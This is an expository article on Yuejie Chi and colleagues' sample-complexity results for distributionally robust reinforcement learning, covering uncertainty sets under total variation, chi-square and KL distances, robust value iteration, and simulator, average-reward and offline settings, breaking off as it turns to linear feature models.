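# Yuejie Chi's work on distributionally robust reinforcement learning under model uncertainty

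## Robust decision problems and their uncertainty sets

In reinforcement learning, a program uses data about an environment to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The aim is to collect the most reward over time. Often the data come from one environment and the policy is used in another. For example, a controller trained in a physics simulator is used in a real robot, or a treatment rule fitted to old hospital records is applied to new patients. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning looks for policies that still work when the environment changes, provided the change stays within a limit fixed in advance. Yuejie Chi, Laixi Shi and their coauthors study how many samples a learner needs to find such a policy, and whether that is more than it needs for a policy that only has to work in the original environment.

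Chi, now at Yale, was at Carnegie Mellon University when the work began, and Shi, now at Johns Hopkins, did part of it there too. Their two central papers differ in the source of the data. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2022; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2024) uses a fixed record of past decisions. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023; presented at NeurIPS and later published in *Operations Research*) uses a simulator. Chi's research web page, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, lists three more papers on robustness, two of them on settings with several learners. The newest account of the theory is a monograph, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi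 and colleagues, 2026), which restates the framework and tightens some of the bounds.

### The ordinary decision problem

The underlying model is a finite Markov decision process (MDP) with S states and A actions. Taking action a in state s brings a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1, and the process moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s,a). These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In a shop's inventory problem, the state could be the stock on the shelf and the action the size of the next order, while the transition probabilities would reflect how much customers are likely to buy.

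A policy π is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Its value in state s is the expected total reward from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Since no reward exceeds 1, no value exceeds 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). In their tutorial *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon, because it is roughly the number of future steps that matter. At γ = 0.99 it is 100, and a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

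To find the best policy one works with Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′), where V(s′) is the largest Q(s′,a′) over all actions a′.

An infinite sequence of decisions thus reduces to a condition linking each state to its possible next states. The best policy picks the action with the highest Q in every state, so knowing Q is enough to find it.

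### Scoring a policy by its worst case

A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) keeps the states, actions, rewards and discount factor, and replaces the single transition model with a set of them. At the centre lies the nominal model P⁰, the transition probabilities of the environment that produced the data. The uncertainty set contains all transition probabilities within a chosen distance of it. For each state and action,

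U(s,a) = { P : distance between P and P⁰(· | s,a) is at most σ }.

The radius σ determines the size of the uncertainty set, and when σ = 0 the problem reduces to the ordinary one. A policy's robust value is its expected total reward under the worst model in the set, and the optimal robust policy maximizes this value. Shi and colleagues hold the rewards fixed. They note that uncertain rewards would be easy to add and that the difficulty lies in the transitions.

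The framework is some twenty years older than this line of work and goes back to two independent teams, whose journal articles both came out in 2005. Iyengar (2002) set out the general theory in an early version of *Robust dynamic programming*. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, gave an algorithm with the same worst-case computational complexity as the ordinary Bellman recursion. Both teams worried mainly about estimation error. Transition probabilities fitted to historical data are slightly wrong, and the policy that is optimal for them can do badly under the true ones. Their uncertainty sets were therefore confidence regions, which shrink as data accumulate. In the work of Chi and her coauthors, the radius of the set instead describes a real difference between two environments, so more data does not make it smaller.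 Estimation error is an additional problem, because the learner does not know P⁰, the centre of the set, exactly.

Iyengar explains the robust value as a game in which the decision maker announces a policy and an opponent, having seen it, picks the worst transition probabilities for that policy. For this game to be tractable, the opponent's choice for one state and action must not restrict its choice for any other. Iyengar, following work in economics, calls this condition rectangularity. In the inventory example, an opponent who makes demand collapse when the shelf is full may still make it surge when the shelf is nearly empty.

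Rectangularity is what makes a robust Bellman equation possible, and Iyengar's proof shows where it enters. Split the total reward into the first step and everything after it. The opponent's later choices have no effect on the first reward, and under rectangularity its first choice does not limit the later ones, so the search for the worst overall model breaks into a search for the worst first step and a separate search for the worst continuation. The worst continuation is by definition the robust value of the next state. Hence

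Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · inf Σ P(s′) V(s′), with the infimum over all P in U(s,a).

(The infimum is the lowest attainable value.) This equation replaces one average in the ordinary equation with a worst-case average. If the opponent had to pick a single demand pattern for all stock levels, the recursion could combine the worst pattern for one level with the worst for another, giving a score that no permitted model produces. Iyengar conceded that an opponent free to choose a separate pattern for each level is not always a fitting model. Under rectangularity, though, a single policy is best in every state, and it needs neither random choices nor memory of the past.

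### Three distances

What the opponent can do depends on how one measures distance. Shi and colleagues work with total variation and chi-square, Shi and Chi with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a fixed state and action, with sums over next states s′:

- Total variation: ½ Σ |P(s′) − P⁰(s′)|
- Chi-square: Σ (P(s′) − P⁰(s′))² / P⁰(s′)
- KL: Σ P(s′) log( P(s′) / P⁰(s′) )

Total variation is the easiest to interpret. It is the amount of probability that must move to turn P⁰ into P, so it never exceeds 1, and σ = 0.1 allows up to a tenth of the probability to move. The other two have no upper limit in general. Both depend on the ratio of P to P⁰, so moving a given amount of probability to a next state increases them more if that state was rare under P⁰.

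This matters most for next states that have zero probability under the nominal model. Putting any probability on such a state makes the chi-square and KL distances infinite, so no uncertainty set with a finite radius includes it. Total variation adds no extra penalty for these states. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 5, and never to a state worth 0. The worst-case average stays at 5 or above for any finite chi-square or KL radius. A total variation radius of 0.6 allows all the probability on the 10, and 0.1 of the probability on the 5, to move to the 0, which lowers the average to 2. Of the three distances, only total variation can therefore account for breakdowns that never occur in the nominal environment.

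Even where all next states are possible, the same radius means different things. For example, next-state values of 10, 5 and 0 with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 average 6.5. With σ = 0.1, the worst cases are as follows (probabilities rounded).

| Distance | Worst-case probabilities of 10, 5 and 0 | Worst-case mean |
|---|---|---|
| None (nominal model) | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 6.50 |
| Total variation | 0.400, 0.300, 0.300 | 5.50 |
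| Chi-square | 0.358, 0.336, 0.305 | 5.27 |
| KL | 0.310, 0.321, 0.369 | 4.70 |

Under total variation, the opponent moves a tenth of the probability from the best state to the worst and leaves the middle one alone. Under chi-square and KL, it takes probability from the best state and adds some to both of the others. The loss is 1.8 under KL and 1.0 under total variation, so the same radius gives different amounts of protection under different distances. Part of the discrepancy is due to scale. For small shifts, KL is about half of chi-square, and a chi-square radius of 0.2 would lower the mean to 4.75, close to the KL figure. No such conversion holds in general between total variation and the other two, because the conversion factor changes with the nominal probabilities. A radius is therefore meaningful only for a specified distance, and comparing results "at σ = 0.1" across distances compares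 different amounts of change.

### Robust value iteration

The algorithm in both central papers has two stages. First, the learner estimates the nominal model P⁰(s′ | s,a) as the fraction of recorded outcomes of taking action a in state s that ended in s′. Second, it puts the uncertainty set around this estimate and solves the resulting robust problem. It starts with Q = 0 everywhere, computes the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation for every state and action, takes the results as the new Q, and repeats. At the end, it returns the policy that picks the action with the highest Q in each state.

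The repetition converges because each pass multiplies the largest error in Q by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, the initial error is at most 100, and about 920 passes bring it below 0.01. This error is the distance from the exact solution for the *estimated* model, so more passes don't reduce errors in the counts.

Each pass contains SA worst-case searches, and each of those ranges over probability distributions on S states. Done directly, this would be slow when S is large. Duality, a standard device in optimization that replaces a minimization by an equivalent maximization, cuts each search down to a search over one number. For total variation the number is a cap α on the next-state values:

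worst-case mean = max over α of { mean of V capped at α − σ (α − lowest V) }.

The mean is taken under the nominal model (in practice, its estimate), and "capped" means that every value above α counts as α. In the three-state example, the best cap at σ = 0.1 is 10, which changes nothing, and the formula gives 6.5 − 0.1 × (10 − 0) = 5.5, as in the table. At σ = 0.6 the best cap is 5, and the formula gives 4 − 0.6 × 5 = 1. This is the mean after all the probability in the top state, and a further 0.1 from the middle state, has moved to the lowest state. The "lowest V" is taken over all states, including those the nominal model never reaches, so the formula allows for outcomes that are impossible under the nominal model.

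For chi-square the search is again over a cap:

worst-case mean = max over α of { mean of capped V − √(σ × variance of capped V) }.

The variance of the three values is 15.25, so with the cap at 10 the result is 6.5 − √1.525, or about 5.27. Here the price of robustness is a multiple of the standard deviation, and an action whose next-state values hardly vary loses almost nothing. For KL, Shi and Chi use a formula in a positive number λ:

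worst-case mean = max over λ of { −λ log( mean of exp(−V/λ) ) − λσ }.

The best λ in the example is about 9.15, which gives a result of 4.70. The exponential gives low values extra weight, and a smaller λ increases that weight.

### Counting samples

Chen and colleagues define sample complexity as the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold ε. In robust learning, the error is the gap between the robust value of the learned policy and the best robust value. The guarantee has to be probabilistic because any finite sample can be misleading by chance.

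An upper bound on sample complexity gives a number of samples with which a particular algorithm succeeds on every problem of a given size. To prove a lower bound, theorists construct a problem so hard that no algorithm can solve it reliably with fewer than a certain number of samples. When the two bounds match up to constants and logarithmic factors, the algorithm is minimax-optimal, and the amount of data the hardest problems require is known up to those factors.

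For ordinary MDPs it is closed, at least when the learner has a simulator, meaning a source of independent samples of the next state for any state and action it chooses. Chi and colleagues present both halves. The lower bound is due to Azar and coauthors; the matching upper bound, for every accuracy level, came later from an analysis of the simple method of counting and then planning, with a tiny random perturbation of the rewards to ease the proof. Up to logarithmic factors, the required total is

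SA / ((1−γ)³ ε²).

Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of samples needed, and doubling the effective horizon multiplies it by eight. A full description of the environment takes about S²A numbers, but the total number of samples grows only in proportion to S, so the number per state and action hardly depends on S. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible value), the number per state and action is on the order of a thousand. That is too few to estimate a distribution over a million next states, but the Bellman equation uses only the average next-state value, which a thousand samples can estimate quite well.

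The robust Bellman equation takes a worst case over a set whose centre the learner has only estimated. Unlike an average, this worst case is not linear in the nominal probabilities, so it is not obvious that robust learning can be as sample-efficient as standard learning. The two can be compared directly because a robust learner with a simulator draws the same kind of samples from the same nominal model, and only the criterion for evaluating a policy changes. Any samples required beyond the standard SA / ((1−γ)³ ε²) are the extra data needed for robustness.

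## Learning from a simulator: when robustness costs extra data

A learner with a simulator can draw N next states for each state and action, for a total of N × SA samples. Shi and colleagues worked out how many samples robust value iteration needs to succeed, and compared this with the SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) samples that an ordinary MDP requires. Under the total variation distance, the robust problem never needs more data than the ordinary one, up to constants and logarithmic factors, and it often needs less, but under the chi-square distance it can need far more.

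### Total variation

Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples required under total variation is

SA / ((1−γ)² ε²) · min{ 1/(1−γ), 1/σ }.

For radii σ below 1−γ, the minimum is 1/(1−γ), and the formula reduces to the ordinary benchmark. Above 1−γ, the requirement falls in proportion to 1/σ. At γ = 0.99, this threshold is 0.01, and at σ = 0.1 the robust problem needs a tenth as many samples as the ordinary one. The upper bound holds for every radius between 0 and 1, provided ε is at most √(1/max{1−γ, σ}), which is about 3.2 when γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1. The lower bound holds for radii up to any fixed constant below 1.

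Shi and colleagues point out that earlier upper bounds grew with S². Those bounds left open the possibility that a robust learner has to estimate every transition probability accurately. For total variation, the dual formula shows that the learner only needs a good estimate of the mean of capped values, much as the ordinary problem requires a good estimate of a mean. The term the formula subtracts, σ(α − lowest V) for a cap α, does not involve the nominal probabilities, so errors in them matter only through that mean. The estimate has to be good for all caps at once, but a cap is a single number, so checking a fine grid of caps adds only a logarithmic factor.

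The argument is harder to apply to the learned policy because its estimated values come from the same samples as the estimated probabilities, and the standard error bounds for averages assume that the two are independent. For each state s, Shi and colleagues therefore construct an auxiliary problem in which the nominal model never leaves s and the reward there is a constant u, chosen so that the optimal robust values stay the same. This problem depends on the samples drawn at s only through u. Replacing u with the nearest point on a fixed grid removes that dependence too, and again increases the number of samples needed by a logarithmic factor.

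### Why larger radii can mean fewer samples

The saving for large σ comes from a limit on how much robust values can differ between states. Take any policy, and let V_max and V_min be its highest and lowest robust values. After any action, the opponent can multiply all the nominal probabilities by 1−σ and give the remaining probability σ to the worst state. This moves at most σ of the probability, so the uncertainty set contains the resulting model. The true worst case is at least as bad, which means that the average next-state value is at most (1−σ)V_max + σV_min. Since no reward exceeds 1,

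V_max ≤ 1 + γ(1−σ)V_max + γσV_min,

and rearranging gives

V_max − V_min ≤ 1 / (1 − γ(1−σ)).

For γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 9.2, while ordinary values can differ by up to 100. This is because if the opponent can send the process to the worst state with probability 0.1 at every step, the advantage of being in a good state lasts only about ten steps.

A smaller range of values means less variance, and therefore fewer samples. An average estimated from N samples has an error of about √(variance/N), and these errors build up over the effective horizon. Shi and colleagues prove that the accumulated standard deviation is at most a constant times √range / (1−γ). Setting √(range/N) / (1−γ) equal to ε gives

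N ≈ range / ((1−γ)² ε²).

With a range of 1/(1−γ) this is the ordinary rate, and with a range of 1/σ it is the lower, robust one.

The proof also has to account for the difference between two models, because the samples come from the nominal model while the errors build up along worst-case transitions. The variance of the values can differ between the two by up to 2σ × range². Since the range is at most about 1/σ, this difference is at most about twice the range, which does not change the rate.

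To prove the lower bound, Shi and colleagues use a pair of problems that are hard to tell apart. State 0 pays nothing, and state 1 pays 1 per step and, under the nominal model, never ends. In state 0 there are two actions. One leads to state 1 with probability p and the other with a slightly smaller probability q; otherwise the process stays in state 0. The two problems differ only in which action is the better one, and finding out takes on the order of p/(p−q)² samples of each. In the ordinary problem with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the hard case has p near 0.01 and a difference of about 0.0001, so it takes about a million samples. Under total variation with σ = 0.1, state 1 is worth much less, and the wrong action costs ε only if the difference is about 0.001. With p near 0.1, about 100,000 samples are enough. (These figures omit constants.)

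Under total variation, robust learning needs fewer samples than ordinary learning to reach the same error ε, but more to come within the same percentage of the range of values across states. An error of 1 is 1% of the ordinary range of 100, but 11% of the robust range of 9.2. One percent of the robust range is roughly 0.1, and lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 raises the robust requirement from 100,000 to 10 million samples per state and action, ten times the ordinary requirement at ε = 1. For radii σ above 1−γ, the ratio of the robust requirement to the ordinary one at the same percentage is in general σ/(1−γ).

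### Chi-square

Shi and colleagues tightened their chi-square results between versions. In the abstract of the 2023 conference paper, they described the bounds as tight up to polynomial factors of the effective horizon. The supplement to the *Operations Research* article contains sharper ones, which Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, also attribute to the group:

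- Upper bound: SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) · (1 + max{σ, √σ}/(1−γ))
- Lower bound: SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) · (1 + σ/(1−γ))

The two bounds agree for σ ≥ 1, where both are of order SAσ / ((1−γ)⁴ε²), and for σ ≤ (1−γ)², where both reduce to the ordinary rate. Between these radii they differ by a factor of at most about 1/√(1−γ). According to the journal abstract, learning under chi-square uncertainty requires far more samples than learning in standard MDPs, which is true for radii well above 1−γ but not for very small ones.

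The argument about the range of values fails because a chi-square opponent cannot move probability to a next state that the nominal model never reaches. In the hard problems above, state 1 always leads back to itself under the nominal model, so the opponent cannot change that transition and the state's value stays at 1/(1−γ). The opponent can still shift probability in state 0, where the next state is random. At γ = 0.99, state 1 is worth 100, while the value of state 0 can be close to 0.

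With chi-square, the learner also has to estimate a standard deviation as well as a mean, because the dual formula subtracts √(σ × variance) and that variance depends on the nominal probabilities. The error in the subtracted term is about √σ / ((1−γ)√N) per step, which adds up to √σ / ((1−γ)²√N) over 1/(1−γ) steps. Setting this total equal to ε gives N ≈ σ / ((1−γ)⁴ε²), the rate for large radii.

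The lower bound shows that the extra data is unavoidable. Shi and colleagues keep the two-action problem but set q = σ/(1+σ), the largest probability that the opponent can reduce to zero. At σ = 1 this is q = 0.5, so an action that nominally reaches state 1 half the time never reaches it in the worst case, and choosing it gives state 0 a robust value of 0. Suppose the better action has p = 0.5001. The opponent can reduce this only to about 0.0001, which with γ = 0.99 still gives state 0 a robust value of about 0.98. The learner therefore has to distinguish 0.5001 from 0.5, which takes on the order of 25 million samples. Under the nominal model, the same difference changes the value by less than 0.0004, so an ordinary learner could ignore it.

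For an environment with S = 100, A = 10, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the formulas give the following totals, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Problem | Samples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | 10⁹ |
| Total variation, σ = 0.1 | 10⁸ |
| Chi-square, σ = 0.04 | between 5 × 10⁹ and 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Chi-square, σ = 1 | 10¹¹ |

Only the ratios between rows are informative. In the proof for total variation, the constant in the upper bound is in the tens of thousands at this discount factor. The chi-square lower bound holds only for ε ≤ 1/(768(1−γ)), which is 0.13 here. Reducing ε to 0.1 meets this condition and multiplies every row by 100 without changing the ratios.

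Every model within chi-square distance 0.04 of the nominal one also lies within total variation distance 0.1 of it, so the chi-square set in the third row is contained in the total variation set in the second. The chi-square set still requires more data, so a larger uncertainty set does not by itself make learning harder. Learning with the chi-square set takes more data because the opponent can make some states much worse while leaving others unchanged, and small errors in the nominal probabilities can change which states get worse.

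### Long-run average reward

Robustness under total variation can also require extra data when the objective is different. For tasks that continue indefinitely, the goal may be to maximize the long-run average reward per step, which weights early and late rewards equally. Yang, Chen and Chi determined the sample complexity for this objective, again with a simulator, in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026). They assume that under every policy and every model in the uncertainty set, the process settles into a single group of recurring states, so the average does not depend on where it starts.

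Without a discount factor there is no effective horizon, and a quantity called the bias span takes its place. The bias h(s) measures how much total reward the process gains or loses by starting in state s, relative to the long-run average. If ρ is the best achievable average, the bias satisfies

ρ + h(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + Σ P⁰(s′ | s,a) h(s′) }.

The nominal span H₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest h(s). The robust span H_σ is the same difference when a worst-case average replaces the sum. (Where the equation has several solutions, Yang and colleagues take the one with the smallest span, and they count any span below 1 as 1.)

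Suppose a machine earns 1 per step at full speed and 0.75 per step when slow. Once at full speed, it stays there. When slow, it recovers with probability 0.125 per step, so recovery takes 8 steps on average. It loses 0.25 on each of those steps, so H₀ = 8 × 0.25 = 2. If the recovery probability is uncertain by σ = 0.1, it is 0.025 in the worst case. Recovery then takes 40 steps on average, so H_σ = 40 × 0.25 = 10.

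For ordinary average-reward problems the required total is SA·H₀/ε². For robust ones, Yang and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors:

- SA/ε² · min{H₀, H_σ}, when ε is large compared with σH₀
- SA/ε² · (min{H₀, H_σ} + σH_σ²), when ε is small compared with σH₀

The threshold σH₀ bounds the worst-case loss of some policy that is optimal for the nominal model, because at each step the opponent can move at most σ of probability between states whose biases differ by at most H₀. If that loss is tolerable, the learner can ignore the uncertainty and solve the ordinary problem. Otherwise, it has to account for the opponent, and the term σH_σ² appears. This term has the same form as the mismatch between nominal and worst-case variance in the discounted proof.

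With the spans from the machine example, ε = 0.05 is below the threshold of 0.2, so the robust term applies. The factor is 2 + 0.1 × 10² = 12, compared with 2 for an ordinary problem with the same H₀, which suggests that the robust problem needs six times as much data. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the lower bound requires both spans to be at least 4 and ε to be at most 0.01σH₀, and the machine example doesn't meet these conditions. Problems with H₀ = 4, H_σ = 100, σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.004 meet them, and their factor is 1,004, compared with 4 for an ordinary problem with the same H₀.

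This result differs from the discounted one partly because the two papers set the radius differently. Shi and colleagues give every state and action the same σ. Yang and colleagues treat σ as an upper limit and allow smaller radii, including zero, for some states and actions. In the machine example, the full-speed state had no uncertainty. If it too has a radius of 0.1, the opponent can slow the machine down one step in ten, the long-run average falls from 1 to 0.8, and the robust span shrinks from 10 to 2. With equal radii, the argument about the range of values still applies and gives H_σ ≤ 1/σ, so the extra term is at most H_σ. With unequal radii the span has no such limit, because the opponent can make bad states worse without affecting the good ones, much as under chi-square. The lower bound covers a class that includes unequal radii, so it does not show whether robustness would still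 require extra data if the radii were equal.

To reach these rates, Yang and colleagues convert the average-reward problem into a discounted one. Moving γ closer to 1 makes the discounted problem a better approximation, but estimation then needs more samples. When the spans are known, the procedure sets 1−γ to ε/(20H₀) if it solves the nominal problem, or to ε/(3H_σ) if it solves the robust one. A generic bound for discounted problems would then give a sample size of order SA·H_σ/ε³. Yang and colleagues remove the extra factor of 1/ε by measuring fluctuations with the spans instead of the effective horizon. Earlier upper bounds for robust average reward, by Roch and coauthors, grew with the square of a span at least as large as H_σ, without the factor σ.

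In practice the spans are usually unknown. A second procedure therefore tries the discount factors 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and computes a nominal and a robust policy for each. It splits the samples into two batches so that it can test the nominal policies on data not used to choose them. It then calculates a lower confidence bound on each candidate's robust average reward and returns the policy with the highest bound. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs no more samples than the procedure that is given both spans.

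## Learning from fixed historical data

A hospital that wants a treatment rule from its old records has outcomes only for the treatments its doctors chose, not N outcomes of every treatment in every condition. Some combinations may appear twice or never. Shi and Chi worked out how many such records a learner needs when KL distance defines the uncertainty set. In their main version of the problem, episodes last H steps without discounting, so no value exceeds H, and the data are K independent episodes that one fixed policy produced under the nominal model. A second version has a discount factor and N recorded transitions.

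### Two shifts and one coefficient

Records like these differ from ideal training data in two ways. The doctors did not follow the best robust policy, so the records overrepresent some states and actions relative to that policy and underrepresent others. The deployed environment may also differ from the recorded one, and a change in the transitions can lead even the best robust policy to states it would rarely visit under the nominal model.

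Shi and Chi capture both shifts in one number, the robust concentrability coefficient:

C = max of min{ d*(s,a; P), 1/S } / d_data(s,a).

Here d*(s,a; P) is the probability that the best robust policy is in state s at a given step and takes action a when the transition model is P, and d_data(s,a) is the same probability for the policy that produced the data. The maximum is over all states, actions, steps, and models P in the uncertainty set.

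Suppose there are five states, and one is a fault state that makes up 1% of visits both in the data and for the best robust policy under the nominal model. Its ratio is then 0.01/0.01 = 1. If some model in the uncertainty set raises the policy's visits to 20%, the ratio becomes 20 with the same data. The ratio can't rise further because its numerator is capped at 1/S = 0.2, so a model that made the policy spend all its time in the fault state would still give 0.2/0.01 = 20.

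C is infinite if the best robust policy can reach a state and action that the data never contain. Under KL, a finite C requires no more coverage than it would without perturbations, because the opponent cannot add new next states. Under total variation the opponent can add them, so the data would have to include the best robust policy's action in every state. If the data are spread evenly over all states and actions, C is at most A, the number of actions.

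### The algorithm

DRVI-LCB (distributionally robust value iteration with lower confidence bounds) adds two steps to the robust value iteration that a learner with a simulator would use. It first thins out the data and later subtracts a penalty from each estimated value.

The thinning is needed because the outcome of one step in an episode decides which state is recorded at the next, so records from different steps are not independent. The algorithm splits the episodes into two halves and counts the visits to each state at each step in the second half. It lowers each count by a safety margin of 10√(count × log term) and draws the resulting number of records at random from the first half. For example, a count of 10,000 with a log term of 10 has a margin of about 3,160, which leaves about 6,840 records. Because the second half determines how many records are drawn from the first, the drawn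 records behave almost like independent samples. Li and coauthors invented this technique for ordinary offline learning.

The learner then estimates the nominal model by counting and runs robust value iteration backwards from step H, subtracting the penalty from each value before it picks the best action. The penalty for a state and action with N records is

c · (H/σ) · √( log term / (P̂min · N) ), but at most H,

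where c is a constant and P̂min is the smallest positive transition probability in the estimate for that state and action. With c = 1, a log term of 10, H = 10, σ = 0.5 and P̂min = 0.1, the formula gives 20 for N = 100, which the cap reduces to 10. For N = 10,000 the penalty is 2, and for N = 1,000,000 it is 0.2. An action with 100 records therefore has an estimated value of zero, and the learner avoids it unless every alternative is just as poorly recorded.

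The penalty's form comes from the dual formula, −λ log( mean of exp(−V/λ) ) − λσ. When the learner estimates an outcome's probability p from N records, the relative error is about 1/√(pN), which is largest for the rarest outcome. The relative error in the mean of the exponentials is at most that of the rarest outcome, and the formula multiplies the logarithm of this mean by λ. The best λ is at most H/σ, since a larger λ would make the result negative.

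Without a penalty, the learner would favour actions whose few records happened to turn out well. The penalty ensures that, with high probability, no estimated value exceeds the true robust value of the learned policy. The policy's loss is then at most about twice the sum of the penalties that the best robust policy would incur along its path under some model in the uncertainty set. Poor coverage of other actions does not worsen this bound, so C is defined by comparing the data with the best robust policy alone, under every model in the set.

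*Sample-Efficient Tabular Self-Play for Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies much of this design to games between two opposing players. Its method combines a clipped coefficient and two-stage subsampling with a variance-based penalty. The number of samples the method needs grows with the sum of the two players' action counts rather than their product.

### What the bounds guarantee

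Up to logarithmic factors, DRVI-LCB finds a policy within ε of the best robust value once the number of recorded transitions exceeds

- SCH⁵ / (P*min σ² ε²) for episodes of H steps,
- SC / (P*min (1−γ)⁴ σ² ε²) for the discounted problem.

P*min is the smallest positive transition probability among the actions that the best robust policy takes. The first bound comes from adding up the penalties, each of order (H/σ)/√(P*min N), where N is about K times the share of the data at that state and action. Averaging over the states that the best policy visits turns 1/√N into √(SC/K), and summing over the H steps adds a factor of H. Setting H²/σ · √(SC/(P*min K)) equal to ε gives the number of episodes K, and each episode contains H transitions.

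The learner also needs a minimum number of episodes, regardless of ε. This minimum is a logarithmic factor divided by the product of two probabilities, that of the rarest recorded state-action pair and that of the rarest outcome in the recorded part of the problem. If both are 1%, their product is 1 in 10,000, so the learner needs some multiple of 10,000 episodes. With fewer, it could miss the rare outcome, which would make P̂min too large and the penalty too small.

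Earlier analyses of KL sets all assumed that the data cover every state and action. For that case, Shi and Chi replace C with A, and their bound grows linearly with S. The three earlier bounds grew at least as fast as S², and two of them also grew exponentially with the effective horizon.

Shi and Chi tested the algorithm on the gambler's problem, a textbook exercise in which a gambler with a balance between 0 and 50 stakes part of it on each coin flip and earns a reward of 1 on reaching 50. The game ends at 0, at 50 or after 100 bets. The nominal coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and setting σ = 0.1 lets the opponent lower this to about 0.38. Over ten repetitions, DRVI-LCB found better policies than the same robust value iteration without the penalty, most clearly when samples were few. The data contained the same number of samples for every state, action and step, so the comparison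 tests the penalty on scarce data but not on data with gaps, which are why the theory includes C.

### How near is near-optimal

The title of the paper promises near-optimal sample complexity, and the lower bounds support this for one narrow range of radii:

| Radius | Lower bound, H steps | Lower bound, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| σ up to order 1/H, or 1−γ | SCH⁴ / ε² | SC / ((1−γ)³ ε²) |
| σ between log(1/P*min) − 6 and log(1/P*min) − 5 | SCH³ / (P*min σ² ε²) | SC / (P*min (1−γ)² σ² ε²) |

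The upper and lower bounds in the second row differ only in the horizon, by a factor of H², or 1/(1−γ)² with discounting, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The paper has no lower bound between the two ranges. The first row is the rate for ordinary offline learning, and the upper bound there is too high by a factor of H/(P*min σ²). With H = 10, P*min = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, this factor is 10,000, and it grows without limit as σ approaches 0.

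This cannot reflect the real difficulty of the problem, because at σ = 0 the robust problem is an ordinary MDP. The algorithm is at fault as well as the proof, since its penalty contains 1/σ. In the example above with N = 10,000, requiring less robustness by reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.01 raises the penalty from 2 to 100. The cap then applies and the estimated value is zero, so the algorithm would learn less from the same data.

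For simulator data, earlier authors had already found bounds that stay finite for small radii, at the price of an additional factor 1/p, where p is the smallest positive transition probability anywhere in the nominal model. Yudan Wang and colleagues recovered the ordinary rate. For σ up to 1, their bound for plain robust value iteration is, up to logarithmic factors,

SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) · ( 1 + min{ exp(σ/p), √σ/p, 1/p } + √σ/(1−γ) ).

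When σ is below both p and (1−γ)², the last factor is a constant. Their proof measures the estimation error by the variance of the next-state values under the worst-case transitions, and does not require an accurate estimate of every outcome's probability. For small σ, this variance is close to the variance in an ordinary MDP.

The table shows the improvement for γ = 0.99, p = P*min = 0.01 and ε = 1. It gives samples per state and action to the nearest power of ten, without constants or logarithmic factors. For Shi and Chi, it assumes evenly spread data, so C = A. An ordinary MDP needs 10⁶ samples per state and action.

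| Radius σ | Shi and Chi | Yudan Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10¹⁸ | 10⁶ |
| 0.01 | 10¹⁴ | 10⁷ |
| 1 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁸ |
| 5 | 10⁹ | 10² |

At σ = 1, KL robustness requires more data than an ordinary MDP. Yudan Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound that exceeds the ordinary rate by a factor of about σe^σ/(1−γ) for radii from 1−γ up to log(1/p), so moderate KL robustness requires at least about as much extra data as chi-square robustness does. When p ≥ 1−γ, as here, their upper and lower bounds differ by at most a factor of about 1/√(1−γ), or 10. The gaps can be wider for smaller p.

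The results in the last row don't contradict each other, because they apply at different radii. For σ ≥ log(1/p), which is about 4.6 when p = 0.01, Yudan Wang and colleagues need only SA/p samples in total, whatever the value of ε. Shi and Chi's second lower bound grows with 1/ε². They describe it as holding for radii of order log(1/P*min), but it stops at log(1/P*min) − 5. Since p is the minimum over all actions and P*min only over those of the best robust policy, log(1/p) is at least log(1/P*min), so the two ranges are at least 5 units of KL distance apart.

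The learner needs different information at different KL radii. Suppose an outcome has a nominal probability of p = 0.001. Putting all the probability on it gives a KL distance of log(1/p), or about 6.9, so the opponent can make the outcome certain if the radius is at least that large. The learner then only has to know which outcomes are possible, and about 1/p samples are enough to see the rarest one. Shi and Chi's range of radii is about 0.9 to 1.9. In this range, if all other outcomes are equally good, the opponent can raise the outcome's probability to between 20% and 37%, and the exact figure depends on p. The learner therefore has to estimate p, which takes about 1/(pη²) samples for a relative error of η.

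These results are for data from a simulator. The new analysis has no penalty or coverage coefficient, so it does not by itself remove the factor 1/σ from the bound for DRVI-LCB.

### From tables to features

Every bound so far grows with S, which rules out problems with millions of states unless they have some structure. Wang, Shi and Chi (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes*, assume that a known list of d nonnegative features φ₁(s,a), …, φ_d(s,a) describes each state and action, and that

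P⁰(s′ | s,a) = φ₁(s,a) μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s,a) μ_d(s′).

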